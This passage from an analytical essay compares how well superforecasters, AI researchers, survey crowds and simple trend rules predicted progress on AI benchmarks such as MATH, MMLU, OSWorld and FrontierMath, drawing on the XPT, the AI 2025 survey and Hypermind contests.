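Two of the four benchmarks reached 50%, which suggests a base rate of one half. However, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam did not start below 10%. Excluding them leaves one benchmark out of two that reached 50%, so the base rate is still one half but is based on much less evidence.

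Counting years instead of benchmarks changes the result. ARC-AGI scores were near zero in each year from 2020 to 2023, and still near zero a year later. That gives four misses and one hit (MATH), a rate of 20%, or 29% with Laplace's formula. Counting by year suits a benchmark on which several generations of models have already done poorly, because benchmarks with slow progress spend more years near zero and so account for more of the cases. For a new benchmark, it makes more sense to count each past benchmark once, from its release.

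Small changes to the question matter just as much, and can move the base rate from 100% to zero on the same evidence. Of the two benchmarks that start in 2023 or later, both pass with a threshold of 40% and one passes with a threshold of 50%. Neither passes if the threshold is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, which is 62.5% on GPQA Diamond because guessing earns 25%.

Choosing which years to include is also difficult because AI has not progressed at a steady speed. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. The best models have gained 14 points a year on it since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. A reference class drawn mostly from before September 2024 may therefore give too low a base rate for later questions, but restricting it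 to recent years leaves very few cases.

A score near zero is also less informative than it looks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from Epoch AI, points out that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, and that models spend only a short time in the middle range where a benchmark can tell them apart. Suppose, for illustration, that new models multiply the odds of solving a typical problem by five every six months. A benchmark at 5% (odds of 1 to 19) would reach 50% in about 11 months, but one at 0.5% (odds of 1 to 199) would need about 20. On a test of 40 problems, the first score would probably mean two solved problems and the second none, so a difference of two problems would shift the forecast by about nine months.

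### The benchmarks people remember

A larger reference class should be less sensitive to such choices. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision and sorts 1,079 score histories by shape. About 43% resembled steady growth, 35% rose early and then flattened, and 22% stayed flat for a time and then rose sharply. A long stall is weaker evidence of further stalling than it seems, because a fair share of histories contain a stall followed by a sharp rise.

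Even this class is heavily selected. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. The sorted histories came from 654 benchmarks, or 17% of the total, because the method needed at least five entries over at least a year. Scores on many of the others may have stopped improving simply because nobody kept working on them. Attention is also concentrated, with the most popular 10% of language datasets appearing in as many papers as the other 90% combined.

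*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) selected its 60 language benchmarks more strictly. A benchmark taken from AI developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them. Nearly half of the 60 were saturated, meaning that the top models' scores were too close together to rank the models reliably. But the benchmarks were between 1 and 114 months old, so this share is not an annual rate, and top scores can bunch together well below 50%. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one speaker estimates that most benchmarks saturate within months and that really good ones last a year or two. Taken literally, that would put the base rate for reaching 50% in a year well above one half, but it is an impression of the benchmarks that people in the field talk about.

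Selective memory can distort a base rate. In a hypothetical case, if models reach 50% on 30 of 100 hard benchmarks within a year, and people later remember 80% of those benchmarks but only 20% of the others, they will remember 24 that reached 50% and 14 that didn't. They will then estimate the base rate at 63% instead of 30%. The bias can also run the other way if a benchmark becomes famous because every model does badly on it.

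Choosing comparison benchmarks by their fame biases a forecast only if they became famous after the result. If leading developers already report scores on a benchmark when the question opens, the right comparison is with other benchmarks that were equally prominent at that stage. Including thousands of neglected benchmarks would make the forecast too low.

Well-known names can mislead forecasters in other ways. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) offered six famous AI companies and "another organization" as answers. The 23 forecasters gave "another organization", the correct answer, a 28% probability. They may have been thinking of the companies with the best models instead of the kind of team that wins such contests. This was one question about a winner, on a site open to anyone, so it doesn't test superforecasters or how well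 people predict benchmark scores.

### When caution is the right starting point

Caution works best when forecasting things that rarely change and have a long record. *Long range subjective probability* examines forecasts that specialists made in 1988 and 1997 about national borders and about which countries would have nuclear weapons or nuclear power, subjects chosen because they change slowly and rarely. Air capture is somewhat similar, since companies must finance and build plants before the total captured can rise, whereas a single better model can raise a benchmark record, and a developer may already be training one. For a benchmark that developers ignore, however, a forecast close to the present score is sensible even if current models could do much better, because there may be no new published results.

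In 2022, many superforecasters seem to have started from the wrong reference class. Peter McCluskey, a participant quoted in *The Extinction Tournament*, recalls that many of them suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments with AI. Some sceptics also pointed to technologies such as the internet, which had affected economic growth less than enthusiasts predicted. These comparisons are reasonable for judging whether AI will transform the economy, but they have little bearing on whether a model will answer more exam questions correctly in two years, because test scores can rise quickly without any effect on growth.

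Past AI benchmarks were a better reference class. In March 2022, three months before the XPT began, Ott and colleagues reported that many benchmarks had quickly approached saturation and that sudden jumps were common. Their data would have justified a wider range of forecasts for MATH and MMLU, with a higher probability than the 7% to 9% that superforecasters gave to the scores AI systems went on to reach. The data would not have justified a confident forecast of rapid progress, because many other benchmarks had stalled.

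## The case for extrapolating trends

Besides the no-change rule, the Forecasting Research Institute scored XPT participants against a trend rule, which continues the past rate of change. Neither rule requires knowledge of AI or a talent for forecasting. Individual superforecasters and experts beat neither rule. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

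If the same is true of AI benchmarks, starting from the measured trend matters more to a forecast's accuracy than whether a superforecaster or an AI researcher makes it.

The case for extrapolating trends predates these tournaments. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI experts, cites a long study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. It also notes that single breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that progress over longer periods has been impressively regular in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy. Some measures of AI, such as performance in games and computer vision, have also followed regular trends, and the survey suggests that AI experts could use them in their predictions. Experts might therefore forecast better if they extrapolated from trends.

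### What the two rules do

Suppose a quantity stands at 40 today and stood at 34 a year ago, and the question is where it will stand in two years. The no-change rule gives 40. The trend rule adds another 6 for each year and gives 52. In general, if *y* is today's value and *x* is the value *k* years ago, the simplest trend forecast for *h* years ahead is

*y* + *h*(*y* − *x*)/*k*.

The forecaster has to choose *k*, and the choice matters a lot if the pace has changed recently. They also have to decide whether to extend the quantity itself or something calculated from it, such as its logarithm, which turns steady percentage growth into a straight line.

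The XPT's many questions about unlikely events suited both rules, which in effect give such an event a probability of zero because it has not happened so far. Suppose there are 20 unrelated events, each with a true chance of 3%, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 3% to every one. There is about a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) that none of them happens, in which case the rules get a perfect Brier score of 0 and the forecaster gets 0.0009. If exactly one happens, the forecaster does better, with 0.0479 to the rules' 0.0500. The rules would therefore beat even a perfectly calibrated forecaster more than half the time, although they would lose in the long run.

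Both rules also work well for quantities that change slowly. The total for direct air capture was 0.01 million tonnes in 2024 and, unless it had been shrinking, no higher in 2022, so a forecast of no change was far closer than either group's median. Both groups had reasons to expect growth, such as plans for new plants, but their forecasts would have been more accurate if they had ignored those reasons.

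The no-change rule is hard to beat in other settings too. Foresight (2025), a journal for practising forecasters, reports that surprisingly few participants beat it in VN1, a 2024 forecasting competition. But expertise can help forecast things that change slowly. In *Long range subjective probability*, specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but not changes to national borders.

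The no-change rule is poorly suited to benchmark records. A record can't go down unless someone corrects the score or alters the test, so a no-change forecast is the lowest sensible forecast. It is right only if nobody beats the record before the deadline.

### The AI questions on their own

The institute's summary gives the two rules' results for all 38 questions together, but not for the AI questions alone. When the XPT began, the record on MATH was about to reach 50%, and by the end of 2024 it was around 90% or 95%, depending on which results are counted. A no-change forecast would have been at least about 40 points too low. It would also have given no chance to an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, which both groups thought at least possible. The no-change rule therefore almost certainly did worse than both groups on the AI questions, however well it did on the questions about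 nuclear weapons and carbon capture.

The trend rule is harder to check. There was no obvious series of past scores from which to project a date for an Olympiad gold medal. On MATH, where one model had just raised the record from 7% to 50%, the forecast depended almost entirely on whether the trend included that jump.

The inputs to AI had clearer trends. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares Epoch AI's range for the yearly growth of spending on AI training with the growth rates that the XPT groups expected:

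| Source | Yearly growth in spending | Time for spending to double |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 34% to 91% | 1.1 to 2.4 years |
| XPT superforecasters | 6% to 11% | 6.6 to 11 years |
| XPT experts | 6% to 20% | 3.9 to 13 years |

The experts in this comparison came from all the tournament's fields, so some knew little about AI. The two groups' ranges overlap, but neither comes close to Epoch AI's. Both groups expected growth to slow sharply, and both underestimated benchmark progress. Someone who trusted the spending trend would probably have expected better models by 2024 and hence higher scores. This is the best evidence from the XPT that following a trend would have helped with AI, but it is indirect because it doesn't show what MATH or MMLU score that person would have forecast.

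### Extrapolating a score on OSWorld

OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, is a convenient benchmark for trying out extrapolation. When it came out in April 2024, the best score was 12.24%, from GPT-4. By the end of 2024 the record was 24.5%, from OSCAR, a system that used GPT-4o. Binksmith and colleagues gave both figures to their survey respondents and asked them to forecast the best score by 31 December 2025.

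The record rose 12.26 points in about eight months, or 1.53 points a month. Another twelve months at that pace would add 18.4 points and take the record to about 43%.

A rising straight line eventually goes above 100%, which a score can't do. Forecasters can avoid this by extending the trend in log-odds instead. If *p* is the score as a fraction, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A steady rise in log-odds makes the score follow an S-shaped curve, climbing slowly near 0%, fastest at 50% and slowly again near 100%. Scores tend to behave roughly like this if a benchmark has a few easy tasks, many of middling difficulty and a few very hard ones.

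For OSWorld, the calculation goes as follows:

- April 2024: ln(0.1224/0.8776) = −1.970
- End of 2024: ln(0.245/0.755) = −1.125
- Rise in eight months: 0.844, which makes 1.267 in twelve
- End of 2025: −1.125 + 1.267 ≈ 0.14, or a score of about 54%

The record at the end of 2025 was 72.6%, so every method was too low:

| Method | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Points below the outcome |
|---|---|---|
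| No change | 24.5% | 48 |
| Straight line | 43% | 30 |
| Line in log-odds | 54% | 19 |
| Median of the survey | 60% | 13 |

Both trend lines were much more accurate than assuming no change, but the survey's median forecast was more accurate than either. That counts against the trend view, at least if it means relying on trends alone.

This is weak evidence, because the forecast extends a line through only two points. The 24.5% was the record at the end of 2024, but OSCAR may have set it earlier. If it did so in October, the rise took six months instead of eight, and the forecast has to cover fourteen months. The straight line then gives 53% and the log-odds line 70%, which is close to the outcome. The two systems also received different inputs. GPT-4 worked from a text description of the screen, while OSCAR used a format called Set-of-Mark, so part of the rise may have come from the change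 of format. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which used only screenshots, scored 22%. With that as the second point, eight months after the first, the forecasts drop to 37% and 45%. Reasonable choices of date and score for the second point therefore give forecasts from 37% to 70%.

The OSWorld outcome is uncertain too. Epoch AI, which analysed the survey's results, first gave it as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. It quotes the researcher Greg Burnham, who points out that a major update in July changed most of OSWorld's tasks, later edits altered 10% of the instructions, and 10% of the tasks rely on live web data. The trend lines start from scores on the old tasks and end at a score on the new ones, which may be easier or harder.

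Still, the changed tasks can't fully explain why the straight-line forecast was too low. By April 2025, before the July update, Binksmith and colleagues judged that scores were about halfway to the survey's median. Halfway from 24.5% to 60% is roughly 42%, so the top score had almost reached the forecast for December with eight months to go.

New scores also give the trend rule more data. Extending the rise from 24.5% to 42% for another eight months gives about 78% with a straight line and 79% in log-odds, both within seven points of the outcome. On SWE-bench Verified, the record rose from 62% at the end of December 2024 to 70% in early May 2025. Continuing that rise in log-odds gives about 83% for the end of the year, and the actual score was 80.9%. These forecasts would have been good, but they cover only eight months, and it is easy to choose a good method once the outcome is known.

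### The AI 2025 survey

The survey is a much better test of people's forecasting than OSWorld alone, because it covered five benchmarks. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after the organisers filtered the data. Most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X.

Of these, about 58% reported up to five years of professional or academic experience in AI, 15% reported more, and 27% reported none. Half expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Epoch AI describes this combination of views as fairly common in the AI safety community.

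Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast, and the last column of the table gives the share of those intervals that contained the outcome. RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution by a human expert.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
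|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

The median forecasts were very accurate on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat off on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, and 20 points too low on Cybench. On all five, they were much closer than a forecast of no change. The forecasters expected dramatic progress and were roughly right about benchmark scores a year ahead, though most people would have called them far too bullish.

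Taking the five benchmarks together, 557 of 684 intervals contained the outcome, or 81%, which is almost exactly what 80% intervals should achieve. But there were only five outcomes, and everyone's interval for a benchmark faced the same one. If all the respondents had given identical intervals, each column entry would have been either 100% or zero. The 81% therefore tells us that the crowd's ranges were about wide enough for 2025, and much less about whether any one respondent was well calibrated. Fewer than two in five of those who answered each question gave a valid interval, and they were probably the more careful ones. (The figure for OSWorld may also predate the correction from 66.3% to 72.6%.)

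### Why the forecasts missed

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. Their reasons are useful for the trend view because they reveal who was extrapolating and who wasn't.

Cybench, the set of computer-security challenges, had the largest miss. Epoch AI read the explanations and suggests two causes. Many respondents didn't extend the benchmark's past scores at all and wrote instead about how hard they expected the tasks to be. Many also thought that a high score would be evidence of dangerous hacking ability and would bring unwelcome scrutiny, so developers would avoid publishing one. Anthropic published one anyway. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting who took part in the survey, notes that the outcome came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of 39 tasks. (Anthropic had left out one of the original 40.)

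The outdated starting score, 35% instead of 45%, also contributed to the error. The median forecast was 27 points above the stated record. Adding the same 27 points to the true record gives 72%, and applying the same rise in log-odds gives 71%. So a correct starting score might have removed almost half of the 20-point miss, even if forecasters had expected the same amount of progress. Extrapolation has this practical weakness too, since a trend line that starts ten points too low usually ends too low.

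On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the crowd's forecast was seven points too high. Some respondents argued that reasoning models are well suited to coding, and others that developers work hard to raise their scores on a well-known benchmark. Several started from o3's 72%, a best-of-five score that the organisers had decided not to count. They reasoned that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve, and forecast scores near 90%.

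None of these arguments was unreasonable, and Epoch AI's analyst thinks they were broadly right and is puzzled that the record didn't get closer to 90%. Part of the explanation may be that only 87% of the problems had been solved by any of the models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark. To reach the crowd's median forecast of 88%, a single model would have had to solve more problems than all of those models combined. Respondents couldn't have known the 87% figure at the time, but a more cautious S-curve would have levelled off below 100%, and anyone who extrapolates log-odds has to decide where to set that ceiling.

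The most direct evidence for extrapolating trends comes from the RE-Bench forecasts. People who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 relied more on past rates of improvement than the others did, and the outcome of 1.13 fell in their range. Those who forecast 1.2 or more tended to argue from the nature of the tasks, which have fast feedback and suit reasoning models. Those who forecast less than 0.9 mostly gave no real reason, and one called the answer a naive guess. However, the people in the middle group used different past rates and got different answers. Few forecasters explained their reasoning, so this is only a hint that extrapolation helped.

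The organisers had listed an estimated maximum score for each of RE-Bench's seven tasks. These average 1.82, but a few respondents forecast higher scores, which are probably impossible. The actual outcome is also uncertain, because it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them. If so, the crowd's forecast was too low.

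Respondents disagreed about why OSWorld was difficult. Those with high forecasts thought it posed engineering problems that more effort would solve. Those with low forecasts thought the tasks required understanding images, which language models were bad at. Epoch AI considers the second argument overstated, because a system can do much of OSWorld without looking at the screen, though few people knew this when the survey was open. That technical detail would have improved the forecast, and respondents could not have learned it from the two-point trend.

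### FrontierMath before and after o3

The crowd's apparently greatest success, on FrontierMath, is much less impressive because it combines forecasts made before and after the o3 announcement. The overall median was 40% and the outcome was 40.7%, but according to Epoch AI, the median before the announcement was around 30% too low and the median after it was around 10% too high.

These figures must be percentage points. A forecast 30% lower than 40.7 in relative terms would be about 28%, but Binksmith and colleagues say that o3's 24% already exceeded the earlier median. So the early respondents expected roughly 11% and the later ones roughly 51%. Neither group was especially close, and the overall median nearly matched the outcome because the survey happened to mix the two groups in the right proportions.

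The trend rule would have done badly on both dates. Before o3, the benchmark was less than two months old and had only a starting level of 2%, so there was no trend to extend. After o3, the only trend was the jump from 2% to 24%, which multiplied the odds by about 15. Extending it would have given an absurd forecast, because two more jumps of that size at the same pace would have taken the score to 99% within a few months. The later respondents' forecasts were too high, but they were right to discount a trend based on a single jump.

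The starting score was also too high. OpenAI had measured o3's 24% itself, while the final score came from Epoch AI's tests, which often give lower figures. The highest score Epoch AI measured for o3 was 18.7%, so anyone who added future progress to 24% started more than five percentage points above that result.

Knowledge of the benchmark didn't prevent mistakes either. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, and its analyst wrote in May 2025 that he expected the record to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. He thought even 75% was reasonable, because about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, and models seemed likely to master both. He now thinks the levels are a poor guide to what a model can solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument without doing all the mathematics. He also thinks he inferred too much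 from o3. This is only one person's forecast, but he was much more familiar with the test than nearly anyone else in the survey, and his detailed knowledge led him to a forecast further from the outcome than the crowd's median.

### A trend that was too slow

The survey also asked for the combined annualised revenue (monthly revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Many respondents did extrapolate here, expecting revenue to double or triple each year. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome, a smaller share than for any of the benchmarks.

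Part of the error came from another outdated starting figure. The organisers gave $4.7 billion, using a number for OpenAI from August 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that the total was about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. Tripling that figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low because revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8. The respondents used a sensible method and a reasonable growth rate, but the rate changed, as it can for benchmark scores.

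### What the crowd can say about either group

The survey is weak evidence about superforecasters and AI researchers because it didn't specifically recruit either group. Some respondents had strong forecasting records and some worked in AI, but the published medians combine their answers with everyone else's. Respondents also chose to take part, and many shared an outlook on AI that the average superforecaster or machine-learning researcher wouldn't necessarily hold.

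In the XPT, the group with higher forecasts did better on every AI question. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but did not score better. Their mean score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for those with longer timelines, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The difference is tiny, and if the two groups were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

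The 2025 survey is a fairer test than the XPT's AI questions because outcomes fell on both sides of the crowd's expectations, so general optimism about AI was not enough to outperform other forecasters. The survey also suggests that people who disagree strongly about the long run can be equally good at forecasting next year's scores.

Cotra came third in the survey and Peter Wildeford, whom Epoch AI calls a regular top forecaster, came 14th. This is weak evidence that people who study AI forecasting do better than people known for forecasting in general, because it compares only two people in one year, and both finished in roughly the top 3%. Binksmith and colleagues name a third well-known participant, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, but Epoch AI doesn't report his rank, so it may have mentioned the other two partly because they did well.

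Cotra's own account gives reason not to read too much into her rank. She made her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before o3 was announced, and was too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her forecasts for 2026 rely more openly on trends. Epoch AI's combined index stood at 154 and was growing by 15.5 points a year, and she follows that pace in her median of 169 for the end of 2026. She calculates that this corresponds to about 85% on the original FrontierMath problems, but uses her judgement to lower that forecast to perhaps 80%, because progress tends to slow as scores approach the maximum.

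In the survey, Binksmith and colleagues asked respondents how many years of AI experience they had, planning to use the answers to see whether experts or non-experts forecast better. They charted the forecasts by experience, but Epoch AI's analysis of the results breaks down accuracy by expected timeline and not by experience, so the survey's most relevant comparison is still missing. Even that comparison would only be between people with and without AI experience, because the background questions did not cover forecasting records.

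## Did either group learn from its early misses?

Unlike the 2025 survey, which covered a single year, an earlier contest covered the same benchmarks for several years in a row, so it can show whether people forecast better after a bad miss. In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

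Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU, both of which Steinhardt had helped create. The other two tested computer vision. Something Something v2 tests video recognition, and the CIFAR-10 question was about classifying small pictures altered to fool the system.

### The forecasts for June 2022

| Benchmark | Crowd's forecast | Outcome | Position relative to the crowd's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
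| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Above |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Above |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Inside |
| CIFAR-10, altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | Inside |

If the four questions were unrelated, a calibrated crowd's 90% intervals would miss two or more outcomes about 5% of the time. If MATH and MMLU are counted as one question, because better language models raised both scores, there are only three questions, and a calibrated crowd would miss at least one 27% of the time. Judging only by the number of misses, the crowd may just have been unlucky.

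The size of the MATH miss is harder to excuse. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, writing in 2023 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, note that the crowd had thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. It forecast 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, with a range of roughly 40% to 60% for 2025. The 2022 score was already within the crowd's range for 2025.

The MMLU forecasts also went out of date quickly. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reported that the largest GPT-3 model beat random guessing by almost 20 percentage points, which put it at about 44%. The crowd expected 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. But in March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reported a score of 67.6% for a new model, Chinchilla, which passed both forecasts before the first deadline.

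Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the crowd did. He called the crowd's forecast of more than 50% by 2025 "a big update" and wasn't sure that the top of his own range would have been that high. He thought he was more bullish than most machine-learning researchers, and some of his students thought he was much more bullish. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were far too hard for models.

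In 2021 the generalists seem to have done better than Steinhardt, the one researcher who left a record, although both forecasts were far too low. Steinhardt didn't write down a number of his own at the time, so nobody can calculate how much worse his forecast was.

Google released Minerva's score on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline, though *AI forecasting two years in* dates it to July. Until then, the best published score was still 6.9%, the same as when the contest opened. If Google had released the result a day later, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been almost six points too high, and Steinhardt's doubts would have looked justified.

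But existing models could already beat the published record. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Minerva, also reports that davinci-002, a model OpenAI had already made public, scored 19.1% on MATH, well above the crowd's forecast. A forecaster who had tried that model on some MATH problems in early 2022 could have learned more from it than from the published record.

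### How Minerva reached 50%

In 2021 there were good reasons to expect slow progress on MATH. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reported scores between 3.0% and 6.9%, and found that larger models did only slightly better. It estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, to score 40%. GPT-3, one of the largest models of the time, had 175 billion, or about 10¹¹.

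Two of their results are enough to reproduce the estimate. A version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%, so multiplying the parameters by 15 added 1.5 points. Getting from 6.9% to 40% takes another 33.1 points, or about 22 more multiplications by 15:

1.5 × 10⁹ × 15²² ≈ 10³⁵.

The trend behind the estimate held up quite well, though the estimate itself looks absurd now. Minerva is a version of PaLM, Google's general language model with 540 billion parameters, that had extra training on mathematics. Extending the line through the two GPT-2 results to that size gives a score of about 10%, and PaLM scored 8.8% without the extra training. The match is partly luck, because the GPT-2 models had trained on mathematics problems and PaLM only saw a few worked examples. The same extrapolation would have been 40 points too low for Minerva.

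Lewkowycz and colleagues made two main changes:

| System | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| PaLM | 8.8% |
| PaLM with further training on mathematics (Minerva) | 33.6% |
| Minerva, taking the most common of 64 answers | 50.3% |

The training material came from web pages and scientific papers, and the team took care to keep the formulas, which earlier collections of web text had often left out. Taking the model's most common answer across several attempts added 17 points without further training. This helps because wrong attempts can end in many different answers, while correct ones all end in the same answer.

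Minerva also writes out its reasoning before it answers. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues found that models were less accurate on MATH when they did this than when they answered immediately. A forecaster who had read their paper closely would have had evidence against one of the methods that worked a year later.

Model size mattered much less than these methods. The smallest Minerva, with about 8 billion parameters, scored 25.4% with voting, twice the crowd's forecast. A 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 had scored only 5.6% in 2021.

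Hendrycks and colleagues had written that large gains would probably need new methods, not just bigger models. They were right, but they had no good way to tell when those methods would arrive, and it took only about 15 months. In 2021, researchers could use domain knowledge to identify what was holding the scores back, but the forecast depended on how soon someone would fix it.

Human scores may have misled people too, because problems that are hard for humans aren't necessarily as hard for a model trained on millions of pages of mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues gave several university students 20 of the problems each. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that he would be impressed if a system solved more than half, partly because most people couldn't.

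### What the generalists could have noticed

Forecasters without special knowledge of AI could have looked at what usually happens to new language benchmarks. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, later pointed out that scores on the LAMBADA test had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it. He also noted that people had tried very few models on MATH, so the forecasts should have been much wider. He thought even a score of 80% deserved more than a 5% chance, though he admitted he had the benefit of hindsight.

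Eli Lifland, who later helped run the 2025 survey, came to a similar view of his own mistakes. In his 2022 *Personal forecasting retrospective*, he says he gave too little weight to the base rate of fast progress on new language benchmarks. His example is SuperGLUE, where models passed the human score in about a year and a half. He also underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn attention to language models.

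The first of these mistakes was a failure to apply ordinary forecasting technique well, so the miss doesn't show that base rates are useless for AI benchmarks. Lifland, at least, thinks he used them too little.

### Whether the forecasters were good enough

One objection is that the contest was a poor test of generalists because Hypermind's forecasters weren't very good. Planned Obsolescence later called them superforecasters, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* called their prediction "the expert forecast", but as far as Lifland could tell, anyone could take part. Steinhardt had chosen Hypermind over Good Judgment Inc. and its superforecasters. He later said that his forecasters either weren't especially good at AI questions or hadn't tried hard enough.

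The forecasters had little financial reason to try hard. Steinhardt's group offered $5,000 per benchmark, spread over four years and 60 to 70 participants. That averages about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 per question. A participant would have had to finish near the top to be paid properly for an evening of reading machine-learning papers.

However, Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to hire Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters he chose for their track record and interest in AI. They saw roughly a one in four chance that the record on MATH would be 50.3% or higher in 2026, but Minerva reached that score in 2022. Low pay and a lack of interest can't explain Samotsvety's miss.

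Lifland belonged to Samotsvety and was one of the most successful forecasters of the period, ranking first on the forecasting platform INFER and ninth on Metaculus, though he has pointed out that he isn't a superforecaster in the trademarked sense. He forecast less progress than the Hypermind crowd on both MATH and MMLU. He finished 70th out of 146 in the 2022 contest, which he describes as slightly above average despite two bad misses. (The field was larger than 60 to 70 people probably because many answered only some of the questions.) Since he missed that badly and still finished in the top half, better generalists would probably not have changed the result much.

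Hypermind's software contributed to the misses. It limited how wide a forecast could be, so some people had to state narrower ranges than they believed. In his notes on MMLU, Lifland asked why the maximum width was so low. He thinks there was perhaps a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU outcome if the software had allowed a wider one. But he hadn't reached the limit on MATH, and thinks Minerva's score would very likely have been above his 95th percentile anyway. Samotsvety used different software that had no such limit.

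A participant who commented on *AI forecasting two years in* says the software also displayed the current record next to each question, and suspects that this pulled less informed forecasters' answers down towards the existing score.

In the contest, paid generalists, including some very successful ones, badly underestimated progress on MATH. The contest is much weaker evidence about superforecasters in the strict sense. Their forecasts for these two benchmarks come from the XPT and were again too low.

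### The forecasts for June 2023

After the first results came in, Steinhardt urged other machine-learning researchers to publish forecasts for the following year, and he published his own on 17 July 2022. He and his students had spent about an hour of a group meeting on these forecasts. They listed what might matter, looked up facts, made initial forecasts and revised them after a discussion.

Much of what they did was standard forecasting. For example, they counted six language models that had set records on a wide range of tests since the start of 2019, about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in a given year is e^(−1.7), about 18%. They guessed that major papers on mathematics appear about 1.1 times a year, which gives a 33% chance of none.

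Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 6% chance that neither would appear. Steinhardt doubled this to 12%, because a slow year for one would probably be slow for the other and because the developers of a new model might not test it on MATH. He combined this estimate with his list of likely technical improvements and a slowed-down version of the past trend. He also noted that he should perhaps raise his forecast because he had underestimated progress before.

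His final median for MATH was 73%, with an 80% interval from 55% to 90%. For MMLU it was 82%, and he put the middle half of his forecast between 77% and 89%. Both outcomes fell near the middle of his forecasts, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The table compares his medians with Hypermind's, including the ones from 2021:

| Forecast for 30 June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
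| Hypermind crowd, 2021 | 21% | 63.4% |
| Hypermind crowd, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Outcome | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The Metaculus crowd's median forecast for MATH was 74%, and its MMLU forecast was very similar to Steinhardt's. The crowd did slightly better than he did because it expected a little more progress, and his larger error was forecasting too low a score on MMLU.

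The two forecasts weren't independent, though. Steinhardt's first median for MATH was 71%, and he raised it to 73% after looking at Metaculus. The change moved him slightly further from the outcome and explains part of the agreement between the two forecasts.

The exact MATH outcome also depended on a ruling. The team that scored 69.6% gained about 10 more points with a better way of choosing among a model's answers, but that result didn't count because the team had used data that the rules didn't allow. If it had counted, the record of about 80% would have been a little below Steinhardt's 80th percentile, and so still consistent with his forecast.

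### What Hypermind's crowd learned

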